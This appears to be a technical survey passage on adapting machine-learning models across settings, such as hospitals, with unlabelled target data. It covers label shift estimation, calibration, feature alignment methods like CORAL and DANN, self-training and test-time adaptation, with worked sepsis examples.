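Under label shift, the appropriate weight depends on the outcome, w(y) = p_T(y) / p_S(y), but B has no recorded outcomes. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from a period when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the model predicts pneumonia in 5% of patients. The true rate may well be higher, because training on so few cases biases the model against predicting pneumonia.

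Their solution, black box shift estimation, needs only the model's predictions. A model computes its prediction ŷ from the inputs alone. If the inputs typical of each class have not changed, the predictions typical of each class have not changed either, and p(ŷ|y) is the same in both settings. The share of target cases that receive each prediction is then

p_T(ŷ) = Σ_y p_S(ŷ|y) p_T(y)

Held-out source cases give p_S(ŷ|y), the model's confusion matrix, which shows how often the model makes each prediction for members of each class. The frequencies of the model's predictions on the target data give the left-hand side. With k classes, this yields k equations in the k unknown target class frequencies.

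For the sepsis model, this is the flag-rate equation from before, with A's error rates and B's flag rate of 24% filled in and q for the prevalence at B:

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.24

so 0.7q = 0.14 and q = 0.20.

Besides label shift, the method requires every class in the target to occur in the source, and a confusion matrix that is invertible, which rules out a model that cannot tell some classes apart. A nearly uninformative model passes this test but gives poor estimates. If B has 500 patients, sampling error in the flag rate leaves the prevalence uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. A model that flagged 40% of septic patients and 30% of the others would leave it uncertain by about 41 points, because the calculation divides by the difference between the two rates. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound on the squared error of the estimated weights:

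‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of held-out source cases, m is the number of target cases, and C is a constant. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, approaches zero as classes become harder to distinguish. An analyst can calculate σ before deployment and choose the model with the largest value.

Some flag rates are evidence against label shift. If the sepsis model flagged 7% of several thousand patients at B, the equation would put the prevalence at −4%. Under label shift, only chance could bring the flag rate below 10%, even if no patient had sepsis. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, which keeps training stable but can hide this evidence. They also propose a fuller check of whether B's records look like a mixture of A's classes, which reweights A's patients by the estimated class weights and compares their inputs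 with B's.

### Correcting the predicted risks

Lipton and colleagues use the estimated frequencies to weight the source data and retrain, which exposes a neural network to the fading effect that Byrd and Lipton found. Bayes' theorem offers a correction without retraining. It multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of new to old class frequency, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

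p_T(y|x) = w(y) p_S(y|x) / Σ_j w(j) p_S(j|x)

Take a patient whom A's model gives a 30% risk of sepsis. Prevalence has doubled from 10% to 20%, so the weight for sepsis is 2. The weight for no sepsis is 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89. The corrected risk is

(2 × 0.30) / (2 × 0.30 + 0.89 × 0.70) ≈ 0.49

Alsulaimawi describes the same correction in terms of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the patient's inputs are with and without sepsis. The ratio does not depend on prevalence, so B could keep A's scores and move the threshold instead. Treating at a corrected risk of 50% is equivalent to treating at about 31% on A's original scale.

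In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate the new frequencies from the predicted probabilities themselves. Their method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for problems with missing data, and alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every target patient's risk with the formula above, using the current estimate of the class frequencies. The first estimate is the source frequencies.
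2. Average the corrected risks to obtain a new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose the sepsis model outputs only two risks, 47% for flagged patients and 2.4% for the rest, which are the true rates at A. With 24% of patients flagged at B, the average risk there is 13.1%. Using 13.1% as the prevalence raises the two risks to 55% and 3.2%, and their average to 15.6%. Repeating this update gives 17.3%, then 18.4%, and the estimates approach 20%, the same prevalence that the confusion-matrix method gives.

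The two methods agree here because the model outputs only flagged or not flagged. When it outputs a separate risk for each patient, EM distinguishes a 35% risk from a 95% risk, while a confusion matrix treats the two patients the same if both are flagged. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to EM's maximum-likelihood approach with a coarse form of calibration, and attributes the method's lower statistical efficiency to the information this calibration loses.

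Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases from each class and applied them to data in which one class made up 20%. EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% on diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver disorders. Using the true frequencies gave 78.3% and 79.1%. On breast cancer, where the uncorrected model was already 91.3% accurate, EM added less than one percentage point. In a simulation where the frequencies had not changed, the correction slightly lowered accuracy. They therefore recommend changing predictions only after a likelihood-ratio test shows that the new frequencies fit the target data significantly better than the old ones.

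### Why calibration matters

EM treats the model's outputs as probabilities, so they need to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk should have sepsis. Suppose A's model overestimates risk, and its predictions average 15% although 10% of A's patients have sepsis. If an analyst ran EM on a new batch of A's patients, the estimated sepsis rate would start at 10% and move to 15% at the first step, even though the true rate had not changed.

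Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, propose two remedies. One is to use the average prediction on held-out source data, 15% in this example, as the old class frequency. They prove that only this choice makes EM estimate no change when there is none. The other is to recalibrate the model first. The popular method of temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by a single number, often left some classes with probabilities that were too high overall. Adding a separate constant for each class removed most of this bias. Alexandari and colleagues also prove that the likelihood has no misleading local peaks, which Saerens and colleagues had warned were possible.

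Calibration reversed the ranking of the methods in their experiments. Under a severe simulated shift on CIFAR-10, with 8,000 images per sample, EM without calibration had a squared error of 0.0080 in its class weights, against 0.0009 for the best confusion-matrix method. Bias-corrected calibration reduced EM's error to 0.0002. One exception was on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where a regularised confusion-matrix method was more accurate when the shift was mild and the samples large. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, reported that a method that updates the class frequencies after each case gave more accurate estimates than EM on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

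All of these procedures calibrate the model on source data. If label shift holds, the corrected probabilities are also calibrated in the target. They are not calibrated if a laboratory test at B reads high, because the distribution of features within each class then differs from the source.

### Class frequencies that keep changing

A single correction soon becomes outdated for a disease such as influenza, whose prevalence varies by season. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a sequential problem in which the model predicts one case at a time, never receives the true outcome, and can be updated before the next case.

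Even one prediction gives an unbiased estimate of the current class frequencies. For the sepsis model, solving the confusion-matrix equation for a single flagged patient gives a prevalence of (1 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 129%, and for an unflagged patient −14%. Neither is a possible prevalence, but if 24% of patients are flagged, the estimates average 20%. The choice of how far back to average is a tradeoff, because a longer history makes the estimate less noisy but may leave it out of date.

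Wu and colleagues compared several methods on a stream of 100,000 CIFAR-10 images in which the most common class alternated between dogs and cats. When the classes switched every 10,000 images, averaging over the last 1,000 images cut the error from 11.6% to 7.8%. When they switched every 100 images, averaging over the last 100 raised the error to 12.2%, because most of the window came from the previous stretch during the first half of each new one. The best window length therefore depends on how often the classes switch, which a hospital may not know in advance.

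Online gradient descent, which adjusts the class weights slightly after each case, was more dependable. Under certain conditions, including label shift, the gap between its average error and that of the best fixed correction shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T cases. When a model predicted the subject categories of computer science papers sorted by submission date, online gradient descent reduced the error from 27.2% to about 25.5%, the same as the best fixed correction. Averaging over the last 100 papers increased the error to 30.1%.

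That guarantee is modest because a fixed correction may itself do badly when frequencies change a lot. Alsulaimawi uses a harder comparison, a model that always knows the current frequencies, and proves that the total excess error grows no faster than √(T log T) if the frequencies change smoothly and few cases are ambiguous. However, the method updates its threshold from its most confident predictions, so confident mistakes can distort the threshold for later patients.

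### Shifts in both inputs and class frequencies

Sepsis might become more common among B's old patients only. That is not label shift, because the septic patients are now older than before, and it is not covariate shift, because old patients with a given record face a higher risk. In 2022 Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, introduced sparse joint shift to cover such cases. It allows the outcome and a few inputs, x_I, to change together in any way, provided that the remaining inputs keep their relation to them:

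p_T(x_rest | x_I, y) = p_S(x_rest | x_I, y)

If age is the only such input, the problem becomes a separate label shift within each age group. Suppose the sepsis model has the same error rates at every age and flags 17% of B's young patients and 45% of its old ones. The confusion-matrix equation then gives a prevalence of 10% among the young and 50% among the old. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SEES, also searches for the inputs that have shifted. It looks for weights that depend only on the outcome and a few inputs, and that make the source inputs resemble the target's.

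One test used real COVID-19 records to simulate a variant that was more dangerous to older people. The share of positive tests rose from 40% in both age groups to 80% among older people and 50% among younger people. A model's accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES identified age as the shifted input and estimated a change of 16.7 points, while the confusion-matrix method estimated 26.3 and KLIEP estimated 1.6.

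SEES's advantage was smaller on real shifts. For models moved between states or years, the typical error in the estimated accuracy change was 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points for the version of SEES for continuous inputs, 2.1 to 5.2 for the confusion-matrix method and 3.4 to 5.2 for KLIEP. The version for discrete inputs did slightly worse than the confusion-matrix method on one of the three datasets. Under pure label shift, SEES also did slightly worse than the method designed for that kind of shift.

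The extra freedom requires richer data. The inputs that have not shifted must still distinguish the classes, and the problem has no unique solution if more than half of the inputs may shift. Changes in many unrelated inputs would therefore be evidence against the assumption, as would a change in how the inputs relate to each other among patients with the same diagnosis. For instance, if B's blood test reads high, a given reading now occurs with the temperatures and pulse rates of less ill patients, so the condition generally fails.

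### Outcomes on a continuous scale

A confusion matrix needs a limited number of classes, but a hospital may want to predict a quantity such as the length of a patient's stay. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend label shift estimation to such outcomes. They aim to estimate facts about the target population, such as the average stay at B, and to state how uncertain the estimates are.

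Their method builds on prediction-powered inference, which averages a model's predictions over unlabelled cases and then corrects that average by the model's mean error on labelled ones. If B's typical stay differs from A's, A's errors no longer represent B's, so each needs the weight

ρ(y) = p_T(y) / p_S(y)

An earlier method by the same researchers let the analyst guess ρ. A bad guess could make the estimate very imprecise, though it did not bias the estimate in large samples. The new method starts from such a guess and uses the earlier procedure to estimate how common each length of stay is at B. It then calculates a better ρ from these results and uses it to estimate the average stay. Lee and colleagues prove that the final estimator is efficient, meaning that in large samples no estimator in a broad standard class has a smaller variance.

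The method still requires label shift and support overlap in the outcome. If A transfers everyone after 30 days and B keeps some patients for 60, A's data contain no stays longer than 30 days to weight. A difference in discharge rules would break the label shift assumption. If B sends patients home two days earlier than A would, patients who stay five days at B have admission records like those of patients who stay seven days at A. The method would then overestimate the average stay at B, and its narrow margin of error would not reflect the mistake. B can check its discharge rules before using the method, and can compare the estimate with actual stays once enough patients have gone home.

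## Training features that look alike in both settings

Feature alignment changes the patients' records, whereas reweighting changes only how much each of hospital A's patients counts. Suppose the average oxygen reading is 95% at A and 97% at B because B's monitors read two points higher. If an analyst subtracts each hospital's own average, a reading of 94% at B becomes −3, the same as a reading of 92% at A. This correctly removes the difference between the monitors, and the analyst needs neither labels nor knowledge of the monitors to do it.

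Alignment methods extend this idea to many inputs at once. They look for a function g that turns the inputs x into features z = g(x) with the same distribution in both settings,

p_S(z) = p_T(z)

and train a classifier on the source cases' features and labels. The hope is that a classifier that is accurate on A's features will also be accurate on B's, because the two sets look alike. But they can look alike for the wrong reason. If the monitors agree and B's average is higher because its patients are healthier, the same subtraction makes a B patient at 94% look as ill as an A patient at 92%, and the model overestimates the risk.

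### Matching means and covariances

One of the simplest methods is correlation alignment, or CORAL, which Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, wrote in four lines of code. It matches the average of each feature and the way features vary together, which the covariance matrices C_S and C_T record for source and target. The procedure is as follows:

1. Rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, separately in each setting.
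2. Multiply the source features by C_S^(−1/2), which removes the correlations between them ("whitening").
3. Multiply the result by C_T^(1/2), which gives the source features the target's correlations ("re-colouring").
4. Train any classifier on the transformed source features and their labels, and apply it to the target features.

Steps 2 and 3 choose the matrix A that solves

minimise ‖Aᵀ C_S A − C_T‖²

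where the double bars stand for the sum of squared differences between matching entries.

Suppose temperature and pulse have a correlation of 0.2 at hospital A and 0.8 at hospital B, perhaps because more of A's patients take drugs that slow the heart. CORAL adjusts the readings of A's patients but keeps their labels. A patient who is one standard deviation above average on both measures moves to 1.22 above on both. A patient who is one above on temperature and one below on pulse moves to 0.5 above and 0.5 below, because such mismatched readings are rarer at B.

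Sun and colleagues add 1 to each variance to stabilise the calculation, so the match is only approximate. The transformation took less than a minute on a laptop with 4,096 features and about 3,600 images. They advise against whitening both datasets, because source and target data usually vary along different directions.

Deep CORAL builds the same comparison into the training of a neural network, which then learns the features itself. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) gives the loss as

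loss = source prediction loss + γ × ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

where d is the number of features and γ sets the strength of alignment. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that both versions may miss finer structure. For example, a feature that takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve. Methods based on maximum mean discrepancy can detect such differences by comparing the averages of a longer list of features, as kernel mean matching does.

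### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use a classifier to measure how alike the source and target features are. Their network, DANN, has three parts. A feature extractor turns inputs into features, a label classifier predicts the outcome from them, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether the case came from the source or the target.

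Write L_y for the label classifier's loss on a case, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the true outcome. L_d is the same quantity for the domain classifier and the true setting. The training objective is

E = average L_y over source cases − γ × (average L_d over source cases + average L_d over target cases)

Training looks for extractor and label-classifier parameters that minimise E, and for domain-classifier parameters that maximise it. Each round goes as follows:

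1. The extractor computes features for some labelled source cases and some unlabelled target cases.
2. The label classifier predicts the source outcomes, and an update to its parameters reduces L_y.
3. The domain classifier predicts where each case came from, and an update to its parameters reduces L_d.
4. An update to the extractor's parameters, θ, reduces L_y but increases L_d:

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − γ ∂L_d/∂θ)

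Here μ is the step size. If the second minus were a plus, training would make the two settings easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues get the minus sign from a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so standard software can carry out all the updates together. The domain classifier is no longer needed after training.

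If B's chest X-rays are darker than A's, the domain classifier learns to use darkness, and the reversed gradient makes the extractor less sensitive to it. In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) raise γ gradually from 0 to 1, as in the original method, which gives the label classifier time to learn something first. The value reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 after half.

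Ganin and colleagues illustrated the method with two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class. The target data were a similar pair, unlabeled and rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some target points, while DANN classified all of them correctly. The example suits the method because both classes are equally common in both settings and a modest rotation leaves each crescent close to its counterpart.

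### Moving source cases onto target cases

Optimal transport treats alignment as a shipping problem. Every source case sends out an equal share of the total weight, every target case receives an equal share, and the algorithm looks for the cheapest plan:

minimise Σ T_ij × cost(x_i, x′_j)

T_ij is the weight that moves from source case i to target case j. The method usually chooses these weights to minimize the total squared distance, with each pair's squared distance multiplied by T_ij. If A has patients aged 50, 60 and 70 and B has patients aged 55, 66 and 74, it pairs 50 with 55, 60 with 66 and 70 with 74. Each source case then moves to the average position of the target cases that received its weight and keeps its label, and an ordinary classifier trains on the moved cases.

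The minimum cost also defines the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Redko and colleagues list several error bounds that use this distance, and *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (Chaddad, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant of adversarial training guided by it.

### The term that alignment does not control

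Ben-David and colleagues bound a model's target error by the sum of its source error, half the divergence d between the two input distributions, and λ, the lowest combined source and target error of any one model. Ganin and colleagues derived DANN from this bound. Training the label classifier reduces the source error, and the reversed gradient reduces d, which Ganin and colleagues estimate from the domain classifier's error rate. For the theory to apply, the domain classifier must be at least as flexible as the label classifier.

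The objective doesn't measure λ, which can change as the features change. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in which perfect alignment raises λ from 0 to 1. Their example uses abstract numbers, but it also works with patients' temperatures. Suppose temperatures are spread evenly from 34 to 37°C at hospital A, where patients below 35.5 are in danger, and from 37 to 40°C at hospital B, where patients above 38.5 are in danger. A model that predicts danger below 35.5 or above 38.5 is right about every patient at both hospitals.

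Subtracting each hospital's average, as in the oxygen example, leaves both sets of temperatures spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, so d is 0. But the patients in danger are those below average at A and those above average at B. Any model that uses the adjusted temperatures is therefore wrong about each value at exactly one of the hospitals, and its two error rates add up to 1. A model that is perfect at A is wrong about every patient at B, even though both measurable terms of the bound are 0.

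### When one class is rarer in the target

The temperature example depends on an unlucky choice of features, but if the class frequencies differ between the settings, perfect alignment causes errors whatever the features are. Suppose 50% of the source cases have the disease, but only 10% of the target cases do. If the features have the same distribution in both settings, a classifier that uses them must predict the disease in the same share of cases, q, in both. Its error rate is then at least the gap between q and 50% in the source setting, and at least the gap between q and 10% in the target setting.

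| Share predicted positive, q | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 0% |

The two errors therefore add up to at least 40%. Training on source labels pushes q towards 50%, which puts most of the error in the target. With perfectly aligned features and a source error of 5%, the target error is at least 35%. If the patients in each class look the same at both hospitals, a source-only model that is wrong about 5% of each class has a target error of only about 5%.

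The same arithmetic applies to transport. Target positives can receive only 10% of the total weight, so at least 40% of the total moves from source positives to target negatives. A classifier trained on the moved cases then learns to classify the regions where those negatives lie as positive.

An accurate label classifier would also help predict where a case came from, because positives are five times as common in the source. Guessing "source" for every positive and "target" for every negative would be wrong for about half of the source cases and a tenth of the target cases, which is far better than chance. Domain-adversarial training penalises features that allow such guesses, including those that identify the disease.

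Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_y − D_z)²

D_y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two settings' class frequencies, and D_z is the same distance between their feature distributions. This distance is the square root of the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, of the two distributions from their average. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound holds when D_y is at least as large as D_z, even if each setting has its own feature extractor.

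For class frequencies of 50% and 10%, D_y is about 0.38. Perfect alignment makes D_z 0, so the bound is about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest. In the temperature example, half of the patients at each hospital are in danger, so the bound is 0, even though the errors add up to 1.

Their experiments suggest that the problem gets worse as training continues. They trained DANN to recognise handwritten and photographed digits across datasets with somewhat different class frequencies. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept improving. Stopping at the peak would avoid much of the loss, but finding the peak requires target labels.

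*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms of this type "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". That is too sweeping when the difference is small, because the unavoidable error is also small and alignment may remove a larger one. The remedy associated with that work is to weight the source classes before comparing features. With weights of 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives, the weighted source is 10% positive like the target, and alignment no longer forces any errors. However, the weights have to come from an estimate of the target's class frequencies, and the usual estimators assume label shift, which would make alignment unnecessary if it held exactly.

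### Tests under changing class frequencies

The most systematic test of this problem is *RLSbench*, by Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023). They took 14 collections of images, text and tables in which the appearance of each class already differed between settings, and resampled the target data to change the class frequencies by varying amounts. This gave 560 pairs of source and target datasets, on which they trained more than 30,000 models using 13 methods. They used source accuracy to decide when to stop training, as one would have to in a real deployment.

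When class frequencies changed little, the popular methods often beat the source-only model. Under the most severe changes, all of them except Noisy Student, a self-training method, did worse than that model, including methods that don't use alignment. Class-weighted versions of DANN beat the original but often still did worse than the source-only model.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

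1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that all classes are equally common, and do the same for the target using the model's current predictions as labels.
2. After training, estimate the target's class frequencies and reweight the classifier's predicted probabilities to match.

The accuracy of the model's predictions limits how well the first correction works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 target patients have sepsis, and the model flags 80 of them along with 90 others. In a sample drawn half from flagged and half from unflagged patients, about 25% have sepsis, which is below the intended 50% but closer to it than the original 10%. If half of the source cases have sepsis, the lowest possible sum of the two errors under perfect alignment falls from 0.4 to about 0.25, and it falls further if the predictions improve during training. The second correction, the same Bayes adjustment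 used under label shift, removes the artificial balance at the end.

Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class frequencies changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they stayed the same. The corrected methods often beat the source-only model, although no single method was best everywhere. On tables, the best overall was a version of DANN that also takes the predicted class into account, while on text it was a source-only model with reweighted predictions and no alignment. However, *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that resampling the target lowered average per-class accuracy by about 1% on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, and its method leaves resampling out.

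### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found that alignment often helps when class frequencies are similar. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image benchmarks, DANN and the transport method DeepJDOT consistently did better than no adaptation. Hossain and colleagues tested DANN on all 20 ordered pairs of five chest X-ray collections. Its average AUC was 0.866, compared with 0.830 for the source-only model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

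That gain is probably larger than a hospital could expect, because Hossain and colleagues used target labels to find DANN's best result during training and reported that result. Three of the five collections were also exactly half pneumonia cases. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model could flag far too many of them and still have a high AUC.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, provide some evidence that adaptation can help even when class frequencies differ greatly between source and target. They compared ten adaptation algorithms, several of them alignment methods, on eleven medical shifts. In one, the share of people with Alzheimer's disease fell from 48% in the source to 16% in the target. When they used target labels to choose the best version of each model, the algorithms' average accuracy was higher than the source-only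 model's in ten of the eleven cases. One possible reason is that target labels allow training to be stopped near the early peak that Zhao and colleagues observed. When they chose models without those labels, the chosen models were often worse than the source-only model.

*Domain Adaptation for Ulcerative Colitis Severity Estimation Using Patient-Level Diagnoses* (2025) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on images of ulcerative colitis but did not align the severity classes properly. Adding whole-patient diagnoses improved both accuracy and class alignment. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the strength of alignment from 0 to 10 on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Target accuracy peaked at moderate strength and collapsed at 10, even though features from different settings were then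 almost indistinguishable. The method compared features class by class, so unequal class frequencies probably do not explain the collapse. Strong alignment had removed information about the classes as well as the settings. Adaptation may therefore have failed even when a domain classifier can only guess which setting the features came from.

### What alignment needs from a deployment

Alignment requires a sample of target inputs before deployment. A new clinic has none, so developers can only align features across several existing hospitals and hope that they also work at the new one. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes this approach for tissue images.

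Most methods also need the source data. DANN, for example, uses A's records in every round of training. CORAL with a linear classifier is an exception, because B can apply the transformation to the model's coefficients instead of the source records. B then needs only the model and A's averages, standard deviations and covariances.

The features must also mean the same thing in both settings. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, includes a target dataset in which most entries are "Unknown". CORAL failed on this dataset because the covariances it matched mostly described which entries were missing. Reweighting also failed, while DANN retained a weak signal. A hospital can check for this problem by comparing how often each field is blank at the two sites and asking staff what a blank means. It may mean that a test was unnecessary at one site and that the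 result is still pending at the other.

Finally, the class frequencies should be similar, or the developers should know how they differ. B's administrators can usually count last year's deaths even if nobody has linked them to individual patients' admission records. The developers can then weight A's deaths and survivors to match B's frequencies before they align the features.

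## Self-training before and during deployment

Hospital B can also use self-training, in which the model learns from its own predictions for B's patients. Noisy Student, a self-training method, held up best among the popular methods in *RLSbench* under severe changes in class frequency.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction, used as if it were a true label. The basic procedure is:

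1. Train a model on A's labelled records.
2. Use it to predict an outcome for each of B's patients.
3. Keep the most confident predictions, for example those above 90%, as pseudo-labels.
4. Train the model on the patients with pseudo-labels, then return to step 2.

Suppose a blood marker ranges from 0 to 40 in A's patients without sepsis and from 60 to 100 in those with it, and the model flags everyone above 50. B's analyser reads 20 points higher, so the ranges there are 20 to 60 and 80 to 120. If the two groups are equally large and their readings evenly spread, the old cutoff wrongly flags the quarter of B's patients without sepsis whose readings are between 50 and 60. The flagged patients' readings then average 91, and the others' average 35. A new cutoff of 63, midway between these averages, classifies every patient correctly.

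The correction works because the first model is right about most patients and the readings form two groups with a gap between them. It takes longer when one class is rare. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 69% of those flagged in the first round do not have it, and the cutoff takes five rounds to reach the gap.

If the analyser reads 60 points higher, all of B's patients are above the old cutoff. Every pseudo-label is then "septic", so further training only teaches the model to flag everyone.

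Smaller errors can also reinforce themselves. When a model trains on a wrong label it gave one patient, it becomes more confident in the same mistake for similar patients, and their wrong labels are then more likely to pass the filter in the next round. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proves that self-training can double a model's loss even when the data have not shifted.

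Pseudo-labels also tend to be worst where adaptation is most needed. In *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) studied ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity. They found that the internal features of misclassified images were closer to the wrong class than to the right one, and that this gap widened with severity.

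Self-training depends heavily on regularisation and on using hard labels, which record only the predicted class. A model already fits its own predicted probabilities perfectly, so training on them does not change it. Without regularisation, a flexible model can also fit its own hard labels while leaving its decision boundary where it was. In a test by Kumar and colleagues on handwritten digits that gradually rotate, accuracy was 84% with both hard labels and regularisation, 46% without regularisation and 44% with probabilities as labels.

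Teacher-student methods use a second copy of the model to make the pseudo-labels more stable. The student trains on labels from the teacher, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's:

θ_teacher ← m θ_teacher + (1 − m) θ_student

With m at 0.999, one bad update to the student moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way towards the student's new parameters. However, if the student keeps drifting, the teacher follows. After 1,000 updates, the teacher's original parameters make up only 37% of the average. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods with averaged teachers also lose accuracy over long periods and on several kinds of shift.

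### Adapting without the source data

Self-training needs A's records only to train the first model. If A may share its model but not its patients' records, B can adapt the model alone, which is called source-free adaptation. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020) gives data privacy as the main reason for this approach.

The best-known method is SHOT, which *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020) introduced. It keeps the final classifier from the source model and retrains the feature extractor so that target features fit that classifier. Training combines pseudo-labels with an objective called information maximisation:

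minimise (average entropy of the predictions) − (entropy of the average prediction)

The first term rewards confident predictions, and the second rewards variety. A model that confidently assigns half of the patients to each of two classes scores 0 − 1 = −1 bit, the best possible value. A model that confidently puts everyone in one class scores 0. The second term therefore discourages the model from flagging everyone, but it also favours equal class frequencies. If 20% of B's patients have sepsis, a perfect model scores −0.72, so the objective rewards flagging more patients than have sepsis.

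### A chain of small shifts

Self-training failed when the analyser read 60 points too high. Suppose instead that the error grew by 20 points a month for three months, and B kept its unlabelled records from each month. Two rounds of self-training on each month's records move the cutoff from 50 to 70, then 90, then 110, which is midway between the two groups in the third month. In this method, called gradual self-training, each month's model supplies the pseudo-labels for the next month, and no single shift is large enough to make most of them wrong.

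Kumar and colleagues worked out how errors grow along such a chain. Their theorem concerns linear models and a loss that counts a mistake as 1 and a correct but borderline prediction as a fraction. Let ρ be the farthest that any case has to move between one step and the next, and let 1/R be the margin, the distance that the model tries to keep between the cases and its decision boundary. If ρ is smaller than the margin and the class frequencies stay the same, then after T steps

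loss ≤ β^(T+1) × (starting loss + sampling error), where β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

If each shift is half the margin, β is 4. A starting loss of 0.1% could then grow to 26% after three steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. More frequent steps make each shift smaller but multiply the loss more often. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss doubles every two steps, so the exponential growth is not just a weakness of the proof. But if the classes remain separable, a model that starts with zero loss can stay at zero with enough data.

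They also tested the method on classifying American high-school portraits by gender. The labelled source was 2,000 portraits from 1905 to about 1935, and the target was 2,000 from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between. In the digit test, the source images were rotated by up to 5 degrees and the target images by 55 to 60.

| Use of the unlabelled images | Accuracy on portraits | Accuracy on rotated digits |
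|---|---|---|
| None (source-only model) | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the target alone | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all of them together | 79% | 38% |
| Gradual self-training, in order | 84% | 88% |

The order helps only if individual cases change gradually. In another version of the digit test, each step replaced some of the upright images with fully rotated ones. The mix changed slowly, but each changed image rotated by about 55 degrees at once, and gradual self-training reached only 33.5%. At B, the method might therefore work if an analyser drifts slowly, but not if analysers are replaced one by one with a model that reads 60 points higher.

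### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

A new clinic without past records has to rely on test-time adaptation. Its simplest form uses the batch-normalisation layers found in many image networks. Such a layer puts each internal feature x on a common scale and then applies two learned parameters, γ and β (unrelated to the β above):

output = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Batch normalisation rescales each feature inside the network using a mean μ and standard deviation σ, which normally come from the source data. Batch-normalisation adaptation instead computes them from the current batch of target inputs. Like subtracting each hospital's average oxygen reading, this can remove real differences between the hospitals' patients.

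Small batches give noisy statistics. The standard error of a mean is an eighth of a standard deviation for 64 independent values and half a standard deviation for four. With a single value, the mean is the value itself, so subtracting it gives zero. Image networks avoid this extreme because each image supplies many values of a feature, but one image still provides little information about the whole distribution.

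Batches from a single class are also a problem, because normalisation removes what the examples have in common. If 64 patients with sepsis arrive together, it removes the signs of sepsis. *NOTE* (2022) found that several adaptation methods lost much of their accuracy when images of the same class arrived together. Larger batches are more likely to contain a mix of classes, but the first patient in each batch waits longer for a prediction.

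### Lowering the entropy of predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further and also adjust γ and β. Their method, Tent, lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, which for one case is

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

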